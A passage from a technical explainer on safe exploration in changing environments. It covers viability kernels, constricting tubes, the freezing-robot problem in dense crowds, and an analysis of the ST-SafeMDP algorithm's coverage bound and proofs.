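Here v is the agent's velocity and ∇g is the gradient of g, which points in the direction in which safety rises fastest. The term ∂g/∂t is the change at a fixed place, and ∇g · v is the change due to the agent's own movement. The agent can stay safe only if some available velocity makes the sum zero or more:

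greatest possible value of ∇g · v ≥ −∂g/∂t

The agent must be able to raise its safety value through its own motion at least as fast as the changing environment lowers it. Greiff and colleagues derive the same boundary condition, with the sign reversed because they define the safe set by g ≤ 0.

In the shrinking interval, g = 10 − 2t − |x| until t = 4, and h = 0. The environment lowers g by 2 per time unit and the agent can raise it by at most 1, so the agent's margin falls by at least 1 per time unit. The condition therefore fails everywhere on the boundary until the interval stops shrinking. To survive until t = 4, the agent needs a margin of at least 4 − t, so |x| ≤ 6 − t, which is the viability kernel in the table.

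An agent can therefore survive a period in which the condition fails, if the period is short enough and the agent starts far enough inside the interval. If the interval kept shrinking at the same speed until it disappeared, no position would be viable. If the interval shrank at speed 1 or less and then stopped, every safe position would be viable.

*Control Problems on Infinite Horizon Subject to Time-Dependent Pure State Constraints* (Basco, 2023) uses a general theorem about moving safe sets. If the set and the system's dynamics are regular enough, and at every point of the set some available velocity is compatible with staying inside as the set moves, then every starting state in the set has a path that stays safe indefinitely.

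The Lipschitz constants from the previous sections can show that an agent may be too slow, but not that it is fast enough. An agent with top speed v can raise g by at most L_s·v per time unit, while the environment may lower it by as much as L_t. If L_t is greater than L_s·v, the assumptions allow g to fall faster than the agent can raise it. If L_t is smaller, the agent may still fail, because L_s is only an upper limit on how steeply safety varies. For example, in the middle of a wide, evenly lit plain, the slope is zero, so no small move makes the rover safer.

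A system can be safe now but unable to stay safe even when the safe set does not change. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which a system at position x moves with velocity x + u. The controller may choose any u between −1 and 1, and the system is safe while x ≤ 2. At x = 2, choosing u = −1 still leaves an outward velocity of 1, so the system leaves the safe set. The controller can hold the system in place at x = 1 but cannot stop it from moving outward once it is past that point, so positions between 1 and 2 are safe but not viable.

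### Constricting tubes

Control engineers sometimes shrink a safe set on purpose. In *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) consider a system that starts outside a target set and has to reach it by a deadline T. They define a larger set that contains both the target and the starting state, and shrink it until it coincides with the target at time T. If the controller keeps the system inside this shrinking set, or tube, the system reaches the target on time.

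In the notation used here, the target contains the states with g(x) ≥ h, and the tube at time t contains those with g(x) + r(t) ≥ h. The relaxation r(t) starts at r_0, the amount by which the starting state falls short of the threshold, and decreases to zero at the deadline. Gadginmath and colleagues call the fastest rate at which the controller can raise g at a state x the barrier authority, σ(x). At the tube's boundary, an allowed control input can keep the system inside if and only if

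|ṙ(t)| ≤ σ(x)

where ṙ(t) is the rate at which r changes. This is the condition from the shrinking interval in another form, with |ṙ| as the speed at which the boundary closes in and σ as the agent's ability to keep up.

If the tube shrinks at a constant rate, that rate is r_0/T. It must not exceed σ_min, the lowest barrier authority anywhere in the tube, so the shortest workable deadline is

T_min = r_0 / σ_min

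In one of the paper's examples, a car travels at 24 metres per second, 30 metres behind another car travelling at 20. The rule is to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind, which at this speed means 43.2 metres, so the car starts 13.2 metres short. With gentle braking, the lowest barrier authority is about 0.70 metres per second, so the shortest deadline is 18.8 seconds. When Gadginmath and colleagues varied the deadline in simulation, the condition began to fail at exactly that value.

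Their designer chooses the tube. If the brakes are weak, the designer can allow more time or make the tube shrink quickly at first and slowly near the deadline. An agent in a changing environment cannot make this choice, because the environment determines how fast the safe set shrinks.

The shrinking interval shows the difference between being safe now and being able to stay safe. Its target is |x| ≤ 2, so an agent at x = 10 starts 8 units outside it. The barrier authority at the boundary is 1, so a designer would allow at least eight time units, which would make every starting position viable. In this environment, the agent has only four. It can move at most 4 units closer to the centre in that time, so it must start within 6 units of the centre.

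Gadginmath and colleagues warn that even if their controller has an allowed input now, it may steer the system to a state where it has none. Ruling this out would require recursive feasibility, the property that a planner with a safe plan now will also have one at every later step. They leave that problem to future work.

### The cost of computing the kernel

For a simple agent on a small map, the backward recursion takes little computation. It tests each action in each state at each time step. On a map of 120 by 70 cells, with four directions of movement and the option to wait, 100 time steps require at most 4.2 million tests, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

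The amount of computation rises quickly when the state includes more than a position. A real vehicle also has a heading, a speed and a battery level, and each new variable multiplies the number of states. A grid with M points for each of n variables has M^n points. At 100 points per variable, a grid has 100 million points for four variables and a trillion for six. Gadginmath and colleagues test their method on a group of six vehicles described by 18 variables, for which the grid would have 10^36 points.

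Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, measured how much computation it takes to find the viable states for miniature race cars on a track 37 centimetres wide. Their planning model had only four variables: two for position, one for heading and one for the car's current type of motion. A grid with points four centimetres apart had 65.5 million points, and a finer one had 157.3 million. Only about 35% of the points on the track were viable; from the rest, the car could not avoid leaving the track.

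The standard algorithm took five hours on the coarser grid and twelve on the finer one. Its guarantee holds only at the grid points, and a moving car is rarely exactly at one. To cover the positions in between, Liniger and Lygeros treated the error from the grid as a disturbance that always pushes the car in the worst direction. This safer calculation took 44 hours on the coarser grid and more than four and a half days on the finer one.

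Once the kernel was ready, the median time to plan a move in simulation fell from 44 milliseconds to about one, because the planner no longer had to consider routes that left the kernel. The average lap time fell from 8.77 seconds to between 8.39 and 8.60. The simulations provide less evidence about safety, because every controller, including the one without a kernel, violated the track limits in at most 10 of 10,000 time steps.

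A race track stays the same, so one long calculation can work for every lap. With moving constraints, the planner needs a separate kernel for each time step and must recalculate them if the forecast changes. Bouguerra and colleagues can include moving obstacles in a precomputed kernel, but only to the extent that their motion is known beforehand.

A planner can't in general save time by handling obstacles one by one. Suppose two walls approach an agent from opposite ends of a corridor, each at half the agent's top speed. The agent could outrun either wall alone, but together they trap it. Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011), in *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles*, note that the usual calculation must therefore restart whenever a new object appears. They propose a modified version that can add obstacles one at a time.

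Other methods avoid the grid and accept an approximation. Agrawal and Panagou look for an inner safe set, a part of the safe set in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely. Such a set may leave out many viable states, but if the model is correct, it includes no doomed ones. Hao and colleagues train a function to estimate the risk of future violations under the current policy. In an emergency-braking test, the learned boundary followed the correct one over most of the state space. A learned boundary can be wrong in either direction, so the agent may mistake a doomed state for a viable one.

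All of these calculations also need information about the future that a learning agent may not have. The backward recursion uses the true safe set at every step, starting from the final time. An agent that has to learn where it is safe can only substitute its certified sets, and without new readings those sets shrink the further ahead it looks.

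## Why correct predictions do not guarantee a next action

An agent that can't work out which states are viable can still check whether its next state will be safe. That check can be right every time and still leave the agent with no permitted action. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent moves only to states that it can certify as safe at the moment of arrival.
2. Each certificate is correct with high probability.
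3. A certificate covers one arrival and gives no information about which moves will be possible afterwards.
4. When conditions change, the next certified set may contain no state within one move of the agent.

It follows that the agent can run out of permitted actions without making a wrong prediction.

For example, suppose an agent at cell 0 on a line can wait or move one cell per step, and its certified sets match the true safe sets exactly. The safe cells are −1, 0 and 1 at time 1, so all three first actions are permitted. At time 2, the safe cells are −2, −1 and 4. If the agent waits or moves left first, it can be in cell −1 at time 2. If it moves right, it arrives safely in cell 1, as predicted, but from there it can reach only cells 0, 1 and 2, and none of these is safe at time 2.

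A safety guarantee like TVSafeOpt's theorem covers only the actions that the agent takes. It does not ensure that at least one permitted action exists at every step, which needs a separate proof.

Greater confidence in the certificates does not guarantee that the agent will have a permitted action left. If δ, the accepted probability of failure, is 5%, all the agent's predictions will hold in at least 95% of runs, but it could still run out of permitted actions in every one of those runs. Reducing δ may make this happen sooner, because it requires wider confidence intervals, which reduce the lower bounds and shrink the certified set.

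### Why this does not happen in a static world

The fourth premise is false when nothing changes. In the setting Turchetta and colleagues study, the certified set never loses a state, so an agent that can wait in place always has at least one safe action.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for policies. Their agent doesn't know how its system responds to its actions, and it learns this over repeated episodes. A policy π is safe if its expected total cost over an episode, J(π, f), is at most a limit C, where f stands for the true dynamics. Because the agent doesn't know f, it keeps a collection of possible models and allows a policy only if

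J(π, f_m) ≤ C − e for every model f_m in the collection

The allowance e covers the gap between the true dynamics and the closest model. After each episode, the agent adjusts the models so that they stay within all the confidence intervals computed so far.

The proof that some policy always passes this test relies mainly on two conditions. First, each confidence set of plausible dynamics lies inside the previous one, so the models never leave the initial set. Second, there is a starting policy whose cost is at most C − Δ under every model in the initial set, with Δ larger than e.

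Suppose C = 10, Δ = 2 and e = 1. The starting policy has a cost of at most 8 under every initial model, and the test allows at most 9. Learning can only rule out some of these models, so the starting policy passes in every episode. This holds as long as the confidence intervals contain the true dynamics, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

Change can invalidate both parts of the proof. If old information becomes less reliable, the agent has to widen its confidence sets, as TVSafeOpt does, and dynamics it had ruled out become possible again. The starting policy may also become unsafe. If its worst-case cost can rise by 0.5 per episode and the agent gathers no new evidence, the bound reaches 9 after two episodes and 9.5 after three, at which point the policy fails the test. The designer could restore the proof by including all future conditions in the initial set, but would then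 need a starting policy that is safe under all of them.

The proof also assumes that each episode draws its starting state from the same distribution, so the starting policy is always usable. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively requires manual resets, which are difficult in practice. Their limit also applies to the expected cost of a whole episode, not the safety of each state. Even if nothing changes, their result therefore doesn't guarantee that a rover already halfway across a crater has a safe next move.

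### Would better prediction solve the problem?

The best-known evidence comes from robots that move through crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe the freezing robot problem, in which a crowd becomes complex enough that the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. They argue that inaccurate or uncertain predictions of where each person will walk have little to do with the problem.

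*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that a robot in a dense enough crowd has no acceptable route, even if its planner knows exactly where each person will be at every moment. The robot has to find a route through the space that those fixed paths leave free. Each extra person takes up more of that space, so the best route can get worse but never better. Uncertainty reduces the free space further, because the planner then has to allow for each person being in more places.

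People get through dense crowds because they make room for one another. If several people walk towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to go around them, even if they would have let the robot through. The "perfect" prediction in Trautman's argument leaves out how people would respond to the robot.

His remedy is to predict everyone's movements jointly, with the robot as one member of the crowd. The method starts with a separate Gaussian process for each path. It then makes any combination of paths less probable if it brings two members of the crowd close together at the same moment. For each pair and each time step, it multiplies the probability by

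1 − α·exp(−r²/2w²)

where r is the distance between the two, w sets how much room they need, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at distance w and 0.87 at distance 2w. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the robot's next step from it, and repeats the calculation about ten times a second.

Trautman considered assuming that people would always give way to the robot, but rejected this because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. The joint model initially predicts some cooperation. If a person keeps approaching, the observations outweigh that prediction and the robot goes around them.

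In a test at the California Institute of Technology, a robot had to travel six metres through a lunchtime crowd in a dining hall. An operator stopped the robot if a collision seemed imminent. The operator had to stop it in 63% of 126 runs with a planner that ignored cooperation, 28% of 89 runs with a simple cooperative planner, and 19% of 108 runs with the full cooperative planner, which made more detailed predictions about each person. In this test, modelling cooperation mattered more than predicting individuals well.

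The experiment measured unsafe runs, not how often the planner ran out of safe options. The planner that ignored cooperation often crept along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. Trautman was also the operator who decided when to stop, and he thought his presence near the robot had probably influenced the crowd. Even the cooperative planners failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre.

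The objection is therefore partly right about crowds, where predicting how people will respond to a robot helps because the robot's own movements can open up safe routes. This doesn't help when the danger doesn't respond to the agent. In the shrinking interval, the agent knew exactly how the boundary would move but could not slow it down.

### Crowd navigation in 2026

In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that freezing is still a key problem for robots in dense crowds. Their robot looks for a group of pedestrians going its way and follows them, which reduced freezing in tests with recorded and simulated crowds.

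In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) simulated a robot crossing a small arena among 11 to 21 pedestrians. They gave one standard planner, ORCA, the true position and velocity of every pedestrian. With 11 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 95% of runs. With 21, it did so in 75%, and it spent more of its time frozen. Zhang and colleagues explain that in dense crowds such a planner often has no collision-free velocity left to choose.

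*TASC* (2026) explains that ORCA assumes each agent will do half the work of avoiding a collision. Accurate measurements and this simple model of cooperation were therefore not enough to prevent freezing in the densest crowds.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning. Its success rate fell only from 96% to 86%, and it was frozen less than 1% of the time. But this policy doesn't follow the rule in the first premise, because its training penalised collisions without forbidding any action. It therefore always had an action available. It reached the goal in more than 98% of runs at every density, so most of its failures in the densest crowd were collisions.

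A robot can also beep to make nearby people move aside, as in a simulation in *L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020). With 20 pedestrians, the beeping robot succeeded in 91% of runs, compared with 70% for a similar robot that couldn't beep. With 10 or 15 pedestrians, however, the beeping robot collided nearly twice as often as the other one.

Some tests rule out cooperation. In the benchmark used in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), the simulated people avoid one another but don't react to the robot, so a planner can't do well by pushing through and relying on others to move. This also rules out cooperation as the main remedy for freezing, although the crowd is much sparser, with 20 people in 144 square metres, whereas Zhang and colleagues put up to 21 people in nine square metres.

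### Can't the agent just stand still?

Waiting is also an action, so the agent may wait only if it can certify that its current state will still be safe at the next step. While it waits, it can keep measuring its own cell, so its information there stays current. If L_t is 0.1 per step, it may keep waiting as long as each new reading shows a margin of at least 0.1. But a shadow can still reach the cell and reduce the margin below 0.1, and then the agent can no longer certify that waiting is safe.

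Waiting solves the problem if the present state stays safe indefinitely or until another safe move becomes available. One of the planners in Trautman's experiment hardly moved while the dining hall was crowded, and set off when the crowd thinned out. But Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Frozone* that a robot that halts or moves back and forth because it can't find a safe velocity may still end up in a collision. Some machines, such as fixed-wing aircraft in flight, can't stop at all.

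### Is the agent only being too cautious?

Inaccurate predictions sometimes leave an agent with no safe action. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes how a planner's predictions about each person nearby can be so conservative that together they rule out every possible movement. More accurate predictions can help then.

The safety distance can have the same effect. If a robot has to stay at least 0.6 metres from each person, it can't pass between two people standing one metre apart. If the designer reduces the required distance to 0.4 metres, it can, even though the people haven't moved.

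Caution is to blame if at least one state within one move of the agent is safe but none of them is certified as safe.

| States within one move | Why the agent is stuck | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Some are safe, but none is certified | It lacks evidence or its assumptions are too strict | New measurements or better-chosen limits |
| None is safe, but the agent was in a viable state earlier | It chose a move that led to a dead end | Better planning |
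| None is safe, and the agent was never in a viable state | Conditions changed too fast for it to escape | A different starting point or a more capable agent |

A designer can make this comparison in a simulation, where the true safe set is known, but the agent usually can't.

Too much caution can also leave an agent with no safe action. Suppose a rover could safely cross a ridge now but doesn't have enough evidence to certify the route. While it waits for another measurement, a shadow covers the ridge and makes the route unsafe.

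### Would it help to look further ahead?

Looking further ahead is enough only if the forecast covers the time the agent needs to reach a state where it can remain safe for the rest of the period considered. A shorter forecast can make a state look viable when it isn't, as it did for the agent at x = 8 in the shrinking interval.

The agent also needs a certificate for every step of the plan. On the line of cells, a single reading lasted at most three steps, so it couldn't certify the whole route to a refuge five moves away, even if that route was safe. Planning more steps doesn't give the agent more information about them. It would need a more reliable forecast, such as a calculation of where the shadows will fall, or a closer refuge.

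A longer plan can cause freezing when the forecast is poor. Trautman describes how the uncertainty in a simple model of pedestrian movement grows with each step into the future. Eventually, the areas where people might be cover the whole space, and the planner finds no clear path. A shorter forecast would leave some routes open, but one of them might lead to a dead end.

Sathyamoorthy and colleagues developed Frozone, a method that steers a robot away from places where it is likely to freeze. It predicts where nearby pedestrians will soon be, identifies those who might block the robot and avoids the area they are about to occupy. In difficult scenarios, it reduced the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. Frozone doesn't assume that people will cooperate, but Sathyamoorthy and colleagues say that without cooperation it is hard to avoid freezing completely once a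 crowd passes a certain density.

*Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for robots that have to visit several places in a building such as a museum. The planner predicts how people will move, chooses a route that accounts for the expected congestion, and revises it as the robot observes new people. This can keep a robot out of many crowds, but the forecast is probabilistic, so it can't guarantee that the robot will always have a safe next move.

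## Choosing moves for the largest worst-case number of future safe states

An agent that is still learning which states are safe may have no reliable forecast to plan with, but it can choose moves that are likely to let it certify many states as safe later. The more states it can certify, the more likely it is that it can reach one of them.

ST-SafeMDP, the planner that Wachi and colleagues published in 2018, uses this idea. They pointed out that an agent may have no viable action when the true safe set shrinks, and that adding time to the Gaussian process doesn't solve this by itself. They use "viable action" to mean one the agent can safely take now, whether or not it leads to a viable state in the sense of viability theory.

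### The problem

As in SafeMDP, the agent knows its map and where each action leads, but not the safety function, which here changes over time. At each step it must be in a safe state, and it takes one noisy reading, y_t, of the safety value at that state only.

In their simulations, Wachi and colleagues use a kernel that sums three terms. The first depends only on place, so even an old reading of a cell remains informative about that cell, as when a ridge is usually brighter than the valley beside it. The second depends only on time and links all cells at the same moment. The third is the product of a place kernel and a time kernel, and covers changes limited to one area and one period.

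The method isn't meant for all-or-nothing hazards such as cliffs and rocks, or for hazards that appear between one step and the next. Either kind could change the safety value faster than L_s or L_t allows.

In most reinforcement learning, the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Here it tries to maximise its safe coverage, the number of certified states it may visit, added up over all time steps until a final time N. If A_i is the list of states the agent may visit at time i, and |A_i| is the length of that list, the problem is to choose the next state s_t so as to maximise

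minimum over y_(t+1), …, y_N of ( |A_t| + |A_(t+1)| + … + |A_N| )

while visiting only safe states. Each list depends on the readings taken before that time. The minimum means that the agent plans for the least favourable set of later readings. It does not cover y_t, the reading the agent will take in the state it is about to choose.

### Returning to states that will still be safe

ST-SafeMDP keeps SafeMDP's three tests for the list but changes the returnability test, because states already on the list may no longer be safe when the agent gets back to them. If the agent arrives at time t, its next move ends at t + 1 and must take it to a state that is safe then. Wachi and colleagues therefore require every state in A_t to have an action leading into A_(t+1).

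This definition is circular. The agent can't work out A_(t+1) before A_t, because the states in A_(t+1) have to be reachable from those in A_t. To get round this, Wachi and colleagues replace A_(t+1) with a conservative set that the agent can already calculate. For any two times a and b, with a earlier than b, let G(a, b) contain every state s for which some state s′ in A_a satisfies

l(a, s′) − L_s·d(s, s′) − L_t·(b − a) ≥ h

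G(a, b) is the set of states the agent can certify for time b from its lower bounds for time a. The ordinary certified set for time t is G(t − 1, t). The substitute for A_(t+1) is G(t − 1, t + 1), which subtracts L_t twice because the times are two steps apart.

A state is in A_t if it passes three tests:

- It is in G(t − 1, t), so it is certified for the moment of arrival.
- It was in A_(t−1), or one action leads to it from a state that was.
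- It is in G(t − 1, t + 1), or one action leads from it to a state that is.

On the line of cells, suppose all seven certified cells are on the list at time t − 1. With the same constants as before and no new readings, the agent can certify cells −2 to 2 for time t, but only cells −1 to 1 for time t + 1. It may still enter cell 2, because it can then move back to cell 1.

If the only way out of cell 2 led through cell 3, cell 2 would fail the new test. It would have passed SafeMDP's test, because cells 2 and 3 were both on the list one step earlier.

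A state in G(t − 1, t + 1) passes the third test automatically, which makes sense if the agent can wait there. The test covers only one move after arrival, so it can keep the agent out of an immediate dead end but not one several moves away. Maximising safe coverage is meant to reduce the risk at later steps.

### A lower bound on future coverage

The objective depends on readings that the agent hasn't taken yet. Wachi and colleagues derive a lower bound on it that uses only readings up to y_t.

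Their Lemma 1 removes the later readings. The light on a cell at noon today is one fixed number, even though the light changes during the day. The agent can therefore intersect its successive intervals for that cell at noon, just as SafeMDP does for a cell that never changes. More readings may raise the lower bound for noon, but they can't reduce it. Each future list is therefore at least as long as it would be if the agent learned nothing after time t:

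safe coverage ≥ |A_t| + the sum, for i from t + 1 to N, of |A_i| calculated from the readings up to y_t

Lemma 2 replaces each of these future lists with a simpler count. If a state is on the list at time t and the agent can already certify it for time i + 1, the agent can also certify it for every time in between by carrying its old lower bound forward and subtracting L_t per step. At time i the state passes all three tests, since it is certified for time i, was on the list one step before, and is certified for time i + 1. So the list at time i contains at least M_i states, where M_i is the number of states in both A_t and G(t, i + 1).

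Putting the two lemmas together gives

worst-case safe coverage ≥ |A_t| + M_(t+1) + M_(t+2) + … + M_N

The true figure may be higher, because the bound counts only states now on the list, and the agent might add more later.

### An example with four states

Suppose four states are on the list at time t, with margins of 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.55. L_t is 0.1 per step, the final time is N = t + 5, and the states are too far apart to help certify one another. A state counts towards M_i if its margin is at least 0.1 times the number of steps from t to i + 1.

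| Time i | Margin needed | Margins of the states that count | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | – | 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.55 | 4 |
| t + 1 | 0.2 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.55 | 3 |
| t + 2 | 0.3 | 0.35, 0.55 | 2 |
| t + 3 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 1 |
| t + 4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 |
| t + 5 | 0.6 | none | 0 |

The bound is 4 + (3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 11. The state with a margin of 0.15 is sure to be safe at t + 1, with 0.05 to spare, but it doesn't count at that time because the agent can't certify it for t + 2.

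Suppose the agent visits the state with a margin of 0.35 and its reading raises the margin to 0.45. That state now also counts at t + 3, and the bound rises to 12. If the reading had raised the margin only to 0.39, the bound would still be 11.

The first term of the bound is 4 whichever state the agent visits, because A_t depends only on earlier readings. The choice of state affects the bound only through the new reading, y_t. A low reading can't reduce any of the margins, since the agent keeps its highest lower bound for each state and time. If the objective also used the worst-case y_t, every move in this example would therefore score 11, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another.

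A state's margin can raise the guaranteed margin of a nearby state. If L_s is 0.1 and the state with a margin of 0.55 is one unit away from the state with a margin of 0.15, the second state is guaranteed a margin of 0.45. It then counts at three more time steps, so the bound rises from 11 to 14. A reading that increased the first state's margin from 0.55 to 0.65 would raise the bound by another two, one for each state.

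### The algorithm

The agent can calculate this bound exactly only after it has taken the reading y_t, but it has to choose where to go before that. Wachi and colleagues therefore look for a state where the reading is likely to help. They begin by splitting the sum of the future counts into two factors:

M_(t+1) + … + M_N = M_(t+1) × (M_(t+1) + … + M_N) / M_(t+1)

In the four-state example this is 3 × 7/3. M_(t+1) is the number of states counted at the next step, and the fraction reflects how long they remain counted. The algorithm tries to increase M_(t+1) by visiting states that might help certify others, and the fraction by visiting states that are probably very safe.

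Each round has five steps:

1. The agent updates its confidence intervals and works out A_t.
2. It finds the expanders, which are states in A_t where a good reading might allow it to certify new states.
3. It keeps only the expanders that it can reach with one action.
4. It moves to the one with the highest score. If there are none, it uses the same score to choose among all the states in A_t that it can reach with one action.
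5. It takes a reading in its new state and adds it to the Gaussian process.

The published pseudocode reverses the two cases in step 4, so the agent would look for an expander only when there were none. The order above follows the paper's text.

The algorithm also has no instruction for what to do if no state in A_t is within one action. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues later described the possible lack of a safe action as the biggest difficulty in a more general version of the problem, and gave their agent an emergency stop (*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

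#### Expanders

SafeOpt and SafeMDP also use expanders. The test is deliberately optimistic. It supposes that the true value at s is u(t, s), the upper end of the confidence interval, and checks whether this would be enough to certify a state that is not certified now. In ST-SafeMDP, s is an expander if at least one state s′ outside the certified set satisfies

u(t, s) − L_s·d(s, s′) − 2L_t ≥ h

On the line of cells, suppose the agent has certified cells −2 to 2 for time t. If the upper end of the interval at cell 2 is 0.65, a reading of 0.65 there would leave 0.45 after two steps, enough to certify cells up to four away. Cells 3 to 6 would be new, so cell 2 is an expander. If the upper end at cell 0 is 0.45, even a reading of 0.45 there would certify no new cells, so cell 0 is not an expander.

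Without this test, the agent might spend its time on uncertain states in the middle of the certified set, where even a very good reading would not enlarge the set. However, the test gives only a yes or no, so an expander that could certify forty new states gets no preference over one that could certify only one.

#### One move at a time

SafeMDP may choose any expander on its list and then drive there along the shortest safe path. Its theory assumes that the agent takes no readings on the way. The drives can be long, but in a static world their length doesn't make the route less safe.

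When safety changes, the route or the target may become unsafe while the agent is travelling. ST-SafeMDP therefore considers only states within one action and takes a reading at each one. It can revise its plan at every step, but it cannot aim for a valuable state several moves away unless the next state on the route also scores well.

#### The score

The score of a state is

μ(t, s) + p·w(t, s)

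where μ is the estimated safety value, w is the width of the confidence interval, and p is a weight that the designer chooses. The mean favours states that are likely to stay safe for several steps, because a high value takes longer to fall to the threshold. The width favours states where the agent has most to learn.

Suppose the threshold is zero and the agent can move to either of two expanders. The first has an interval of 0.55 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.6. The second has an interval of 0.15 to 0.55, with a mean of 0.35. With p = 0.5, the scores are 0.65 and 0.55, so the agent goes to the first state, which is safer. With p = 3, the value Wachi and colleagues use in their simulations, the scores are 0.9 and 1.55, so it goes to the second, which is more uncertain.

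If an accurate reading confirms the mean, the second choice is better for future coverage. The margin at the first state can rise by only about 0.05, which is too little for that state to count at another time step in the four-state example. The margin at the second state can rise from 0.15 to nearly 0.35, which is enough for that state to count at two more time steps.

The score has the same form as a rule that Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues analysed in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). Their rule searches for the point where an unknown function is highest, such as the hottest place in a building, by picking the point with the highest upper confidence bound. They explain that choosing by the mean alone tends to leave the search stuck at a local peak, while choosing by uncertainty alone wastes measurements on places unlikely to contain the maximum.

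When the interval is centred on the mean, p = 0.5 makes the ST-SafeMDP score equal to the upper confidence bound, and p = 3 gives uncertainty six times as much weight. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for many common kernels, the average shortfall of their rule from the maximum tends to zero. That result doesn't carry over to ST-SafeMDP because it assumes a fixed function and a search that can measure any point at any time. Seeking a large safe set is also a different aim from seeking the brightest cell.

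SafeMDP and TVSafeOpt, the method of Li and colleagues, both choose by the width of the interval alone. In a static world, even a barely safe state stays on the list permanently. If safety can fall by L_t at each step, a small margin can soon run out, which is a reason to consider the mean as well as the width.

### Why a high score does not guarantee the best coverage

Wachi and colleagues prove the lower bound and describe their algorithm as maximising it, but their theorem doesn't show that the state with the highest score does so.

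One mismatch is that expanders are states that might help to certify something outside the current certified set, whereas M_i counts only states already on the list. In the four-state example, a reading that certified a fifth state would leave the bound at 11. The fifth state could still increase the real safe coverage if it joined a later list, so looking for expanders makes sense for the original objective, but the lower bound doesn't measure that benefit. Conversely, the reading that raised a margin from 0.35 to 0.45 increased the bound without certifying any new state, so it could have come from a state that was not an expander.

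The score also ignores how many other states a reading would help. Suppose the agent can move to either of two expanders, X and Y, each with a mean of 0.55. The interval at X is 0.15 to 0.95, and no other state on the list is near X. The interval at Y is 0.25 to 0.85, and four states on the list, each with a margin of 0.15, are one unit from Y. The threshold is zero, L_s and L_t are both 0.1, and N is t + 5. An accurate reading at either expander would raise its lower bound to just under 0.55.

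| | Expander X | Expander Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score with p = 3 | 2.95 | 2.35 |
| Increase in the bound from the state itself | 4 | 3 |
| Increase from its neighbours | 0 | 12 |
| Total increase | 4 | 15 |

The agent goes to X because X has the wider interval, even though a reading at Y would add almost four times as much to the bound.

The objective includes the final time N, but the algorithm doesn't use N to choose moves. An agent with five steps left would make the same choice as one with 500 if their readings, lists and positions were the same. Choosing a high mean favours states with lasting margins, but the score doesn't reflect whether the extra time will be useful.

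*Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer, 2024) takes future times into account more directly, but its purpose is to learn an accurate model of a changing system, such as an engine. Among the measurements that are probably safe, its method picks the one that most reduces the model's variance, averaged over the present and the future. The method can calculate this reduction before measuring because the variance depends on where and when the measurement is taken, not on its result.

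Safe coverage depends on the measured value. Readings of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce the variance by the same amount, but only the higher one is likely to certify more states. Safe coverage also counts only safe states, whereas an accurate model is useful to Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer whether it shows that a setting is safe or unsafe.

An agent could estimate the effect on coverage by simulating readings. For each state within one move, it would draw readings from the Gaussian process, update its lower bounds after each one and average the resulting values of the bound. With five possible moves and 100 simulated readings for each, it would recalculate its margins across the map 500 times at every step. The estimate would still leave out states that join the list later, unless the agent also simulated future lists. The score that Wachi and colleagues chose needs only one mean and one interval for each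 possible move.

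## What worst-case coverage proves, achieves and leaves out

ST-SafeMDP comes with one theorem about safety and another about coverage. Neither shows that the agent will always have a permitted action.

### What the safety theorem covers

The safety theorem assumes that the seed set is safe, that L_s and L_t are true limits, and that β follows the same formula as in SafeMDP. Under these assumptions, if the agent picks its next state from those on its list that are one action away, that state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem also assumes that such a state exists, so it guarantees nothing when there is none.

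The published proof is also weak where it assumes that the agent's lower bound can fall no faster than L_s and L_t allow. The paper's assumptions place those limits only on the safety function itself. In the earlier example with a kernel that decays over time, the lower bound fell from 0.85 to 0.47 in one step, a drop of 0.38, which is far more than an L_t of 0.1 allows.

The theorem's conclusion still stands, because it follows directly from applying L_s and L_t to the true safety value instead of the lower bound.

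The experiments don't test this guarantee, because Wachi and colleagues fix β at 2 instead of using the formula. With β = 2, the true safety value will be below the agent's lower bound about 8% of the time, even if the Gaussian process describes the environment correctly.

The formula would also be hard to use over a long mission. In it, β grows with the information term γ. The paper's supplement gives an upper bound on γ for kernels that combine place and time, but for the smooth time kernel used in the experiments, that bound grows faster than the number of steps. An agent that calculated β from the bound would become more cautious the longer it ran.

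### An equality that is only a lower bound

The coverage theorem states that worst-case safe coverage equals |A_t| + M_(t+1) + … + M_N, where A_t is the list of states the agent may visit now and M_i is the number of those states that it is already guaranteed to be allowed to visit at a later time i. The proof in the supplement argues only that coverage is at least this large.

The total is only a lower bound on worst-case coverage, so the move with the highest total may not have the best worst case. For example, one move might have a total of 12 and a true worst case of 13, while another has a total of 11 and a true worst case of 15 because it lets the agent add new states to its list later.

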